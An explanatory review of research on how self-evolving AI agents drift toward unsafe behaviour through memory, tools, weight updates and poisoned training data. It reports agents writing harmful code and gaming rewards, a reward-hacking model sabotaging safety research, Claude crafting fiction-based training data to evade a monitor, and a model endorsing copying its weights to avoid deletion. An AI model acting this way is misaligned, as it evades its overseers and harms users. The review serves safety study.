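In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that unintentionally makes an agent harmful. They studied agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

| What changed | What the agent practised | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
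|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Repairing software bugs | Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Programming exercises | Refused to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights | Coding problems it set itself | Responded safely to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The practice tasks were all harmless, so these are effects of ordinary use. The memory agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and began the safety test with short strategies from three rounds of bug fixing. It produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. Refusals fell by more than twice as much, so many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't result in harmful code.

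The new workflow generated three answers and picked the best. Although this looked harmless, the picking step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was sometimes the most harmful one. The models that changed their weights became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. Another agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, stopped avoiding phishing sites.

The fixes took little effort and only partly worked. For memory, the fix was a sentence telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. For the workflow, it was a safety reminder, and for the model with new weights, it was a short round of safety training.

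In the tool experiment, agents built a tool for one task and reused it on a second where security mattered. Across eight models, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The experiment has no "before" measurement, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from reuse. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in public software projects. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of these projects. Instructing it to check for danger raised its refusal rate to 69%.

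One experiment shows how a poor reward can make an agent less safe. A customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and its safety collapsed around round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The expense agent's note about employees who object would be a similar mistake. Each safety check of the service agent used only ten questions, so the timing of the collapse may not mean much.

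They also wrote histories for 40 cases, each showing one kind of action always earning good feedback, and tested seven leading models on them. Several models chose that kind of action more than 60% of the time, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. In one case, the agent suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without the histories, no model behaved unsafely. But because people wrote these histories, the results don't show how often real work would produce similar ones.

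### Harmless memories

The memory result in *Your Agent May Misevolve* might be due to the length of the prompt rather than the stored experience, because a longer prompt could distract the model from its safety training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this explanation. The agents stored experience from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests. For comparison, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often each agent carried out the harmful requests.

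| Model | No experience | Stored experience | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains little of the change. Zhao and colleagues think the content of the memories made the agents more inclined to act. A record of a successful task describes how to finish a job, and an agent that has done only harmless jobs has no record of refusing one. Safety got worse as the agents retrieved more memories at once and did not recover in runs of up to 800 steps.

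Some of the extra harm came from greater competence. In simulated household tasks, 18% to 39% of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe did so mainly because the memories had fixed a formatting problem that used to stop the agent from finishing. A safety test before deployment could miss this kind of danger if the agent can't yet complete the harmful task.

Adding records of refusals to the memory limited the damage, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A company would have to choose the mix of refusals and other records carefully, and the right mix probably depends on the job.

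Ordinary memories can also do harm without a harmful request. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied stored preferences such as impatience or a wish to save money. An agent that remembers Priya's thrift might choose the cheapest and least reliable backup for the company's tax records. Across 105 scenarios, such memories led agents to choose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to bring out this effect, so these rates don't predict how often it happens in normal use. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

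### The same agent without the learning

CL-Bench measures learning by comparing an agent with a copy that remembers nothing. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) applies the same idea to safety. It tests a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant does several tasks and can change its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. It then stops learning and attempts new tasks, each of which it could complete safely. A copy that has learned nothing attempts the same new tasks.

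Learning made the assistants more useful. Across three models, they completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies. But the assistants also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies never did.

The copies' failure rate was zero because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. An automated search rewrote each task up to five times to find a version that the learning agent would fail and the copy would pass. Across all the versions tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). This eight-point increase is much more believable than one of 44 points, but it may still be too high because the search targeted failures by the learning agents.

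The failures usually happened because an agent applied a sensible lesson too widely. An assistant might learn to combine records from several sources for a medical appointment, then do the same when an employer asks a question. Changes to tools led to failures most often, at 56%, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the user asked it to.

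Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the model's reasoning before the answer is sent. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changes to memory or instructions but only 55% of those caused by tools. An agent's reasoning can show nothing suspicious even when it uses a faulty tool, so someone also has to inspect the tool or its output.

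### Skills that an attacker has corrupted

In the experiments on ordinary use, harm came from agents applying good lessons in the wrong situations. An attacker can instead give an agent malicious tasks and hope it saves what it did. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in August in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, using four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent did nine malicious tasks mixed with nine harmless ones and saved skills as it went. The researchers then deleted everything except the skills and gave each agent three new harmless tasks.

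An agent does harm on these final tasks only if it saves an unsafe skill, retrieves it later and follows it. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm in the new session. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, so most of the harm in this experiment came from the attacker.

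In two of the combinations, the first three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm from 16% to 35%, and six more raised it only to 41%. The starting rate of 16% is surprisingly high, since agents without saved skills did almost no harm in the main experiment. When harmless tasks were mixed in, the agent revised other parts of the skill but kept the unsafe step. The effect lasted to the end of the 21 tasks, but the experiment can't show whether it would last for months.

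Several defences worked well in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Mao and colleagues' own method, SafeEvolve, uses one model to look for unsafe steps in each new skill and another to delete them. SafeEvolve also retires skills that later cause harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, checks that a repaired skill is still useful. The table converts the reported rates into numbers of tasks.

| Defence | Final tasks with harm, out of 150 | Final tasks completed |
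|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 53.3% |
| ClawKeeper | 11 | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 7 | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 6 | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but only by one task, and it made the agent much less useful. SecureClaw, an existing tool that tightens an agent's security settings by fixed rules, looks like the better choice on these figures. However, agents retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7% of final tasks with SafeEvolve, compared with 24.7% with SecureClaw, and this difference could matter more over a longer period.

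Finding a bad memory in a running agent is harder. The clearest test is to repeat a task without the memory and see whether the agent behaves differently, but a live service can't easily do this for every request. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes this problem and argues for detectors that keep these repeat runs out of the live system.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

A bad note affects an agent only when the note is in its prompt, but training the weights on bad examples can change the agent's behaviour far beyond those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. A blog post about the study, *Emergent Misalignment*, quotes one answer: "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

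Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes their control experiments in a FAR.AI talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code caused almost none when the user in each example had asked for insecure code and given a reason. The misaligned models also refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

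These results suggest that a model learns from what an example implies about its author. Someone who gives a user unsafe code without telling them is probably malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a computer security class is being helpful. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes later work that supports this explanation. Some misaligned models wrote that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", and researchers found something inside the network that they could adjust to make a model more or less evil. Soligo (2025) lists similar findings by OpenAI in frontier models.

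A single evil persona probably doesn't explain every case, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that bad medical, sports and financial advice affect a model in similar ways, but that insecure code affects it differently.

A poor reward can also lead to emergent misalignment. Evans describes how a model trained by Anthropic learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. When researchers used it in Claude Code to help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

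IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that three measures reduced the problem: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that cheating no longer implies bad character. It almost eliminated blatant misalignment, and Anthropic already uses it to train Claude.

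Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that this training can entrench bad behaviour the model already has.

### Training on an agent's own work

Suppose the expense agent has approved some claims without opening the receipts, and nobody noticed. If its developer counts these approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to skip a check and not mention it, much like the model that supplied insecure code. If Priya had told it to ignore receipts under £5, training on the same approvals should do less damage, provided the training data includes her instruction. This is only an inference from the controls Evans describes, but it is a reason to keep instructions and explanations in an agent's work records.

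Removing openly bad records may not be enough to keep an agent safe. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that examples of good conduct in one setting can produce unsafe or intrusive conduct in another. For example, an accounts agent should ask who came to dinner, but it would usually be intrusive for a general assistant to ask the same question.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows that content screens can miss training data that makes a model misaligned. The researchers trained models on false facts in two ways, only one of which caused misalignment. Two automated screens flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any of these datasets and couldn't distinguish the two kinds. The same screens flagged over 75% of openly bad medical advice, so they could detect obvious harm.

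*Follow the Gradient* (2026) instead compares the weight change that each training example would cause with the changes associated with harmful behaviour. In its best result on insecure code, the method ranked a flawed example above a harmless one about 87% of the time. That could help a developer decide which records to inspect first, but the method would miss too many flawed examples to be the only check.

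An attacker could also write training data to get past a screen. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a Claude model could write examples that misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic runs on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

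The test was deliberately one-sided, the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The test shows that data like these exist, but not that they are common in ordinary conversations. Such data would be hard to exclude by category because many people use chatbots to write harmless fiction.

### How clean data can strengthen bad data

Some training examples have almost no effect alone but a strong effect when mixed with others. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered 72% of Michael's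 questions in German and still answered everyone else in English.

The clean lists helped the model work out what was special about the others. In the first dataset, every example had both a number task and the name Michael, so nothing linked the hidden habit to the name in particular. Clarke and colleagues summarise the idea in a simple model of how much of the habit the copy learns:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

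Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, if the clean tasks are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they are the same. The constants a and c represent how difficult it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. The team chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% isn't independent support for the formula.

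The effect also appeared in a safety experiment that used inoculation prompting. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating, all with a prompt saying that only the grade mattered. Under that prompt, the share of test questions that the model gave misaligned answers to rose from 4.3% before training to 6.7%. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean ones with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt reached 15.7%. The 6.7% and 15.7% figures are the highest rates reached during training, so the final rates may have been lower.

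Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so the inoculation protected normal use. But a user might later write something like the cheating prompt, and the model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time under a similar prompt it had never seen.

An expense agent could pick up a hidden habit in the same way. If it trained on records from 20 offices, and one office had approved claims without documents, the records from the other 19 might teach it to approve such claims only for that office. The habit would not show up in a test that never mentioned the office. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested anything this realistic, since they used small models and poisoned data they had built themselves. In the number experiment, the effect disappeared when the poisoned examples had no distinguishing feature.

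### A new fact about AI

Learning something about the world might also change how an agent behaves. In *learning new facts can change llm behaviour*, Juggins (2026) taught Qwen3-32B the invented fact that in 2027 a respected research group concludes that some advanced AI systems are moral persons. The training used 6,903 artificial documents that all treated this as true.

Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user in return for degrading work. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained model did 38% of the time. Putting the invented fact in the original model's prompt had an even larger effect, so an agent could change in this way without new weights.

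In longer interviews about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the invented report covered only 11 other systems. It also said that secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion would be right, but that disabling a shutdown mechanism would be illegitimate.

But what the model said about its own interests had little effect on how it behaved at work. In five other scenarios, including one in which it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown, it acted much like the original model. A seventh scenario was largely inconclusive because the trained model kept inventing tool calls. With only five runs of each scenario, Juggins could have missed a rare change. The model may also have failed to connect the fact to situations that didn't mention it, just as deployed agents often fail to connect their notes to new situations. A model that generalised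 better might change more.

The experiment involved no attacker or poor reward. A deployed agent could read a real report with a similar conclusion during its ordinary work, though it would probably not read 6,903 documents that all agreed.

### Which fears have come true

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that an agent's goals could change through practice, reflection or contact with other copies of itself. The evidence is strongest for practice, and there is very little for the other two.

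| Feared change | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A poor reward teaches bad conduct | Cursor's Composer made invalid tool calls and asked needless questions | Observed in a live product |
| Harmless experience makes an agent less careful | Zhao and colleagues; Das and colleagues | Observed in simulations, without an attacker |
| A narrow bad habit spreads to other conduct | Models trained on insecure code or cheating | Produced in laboratory training |
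| An attacker's task leaves a lasting bad skill | Mao and colleagues | Built on purpose |
| An agent changes its own values by reflecting | Juggins changed a belief, but not through reflection | Untested |
| Goals spread between copies of an agent | An attack that passes on a harmful skill | Built on purpose for skills, untested for goals |

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists dozens of attacks, defences and benchmarks, including EVOMAL, the attack in the last row. EVOMAL copies a skill that someone designed to be harmful, whereas Mallen feared that an agent would develop its own goal and try to pass it on. None of these experiments gave an agent both a reason and enough time to do that.
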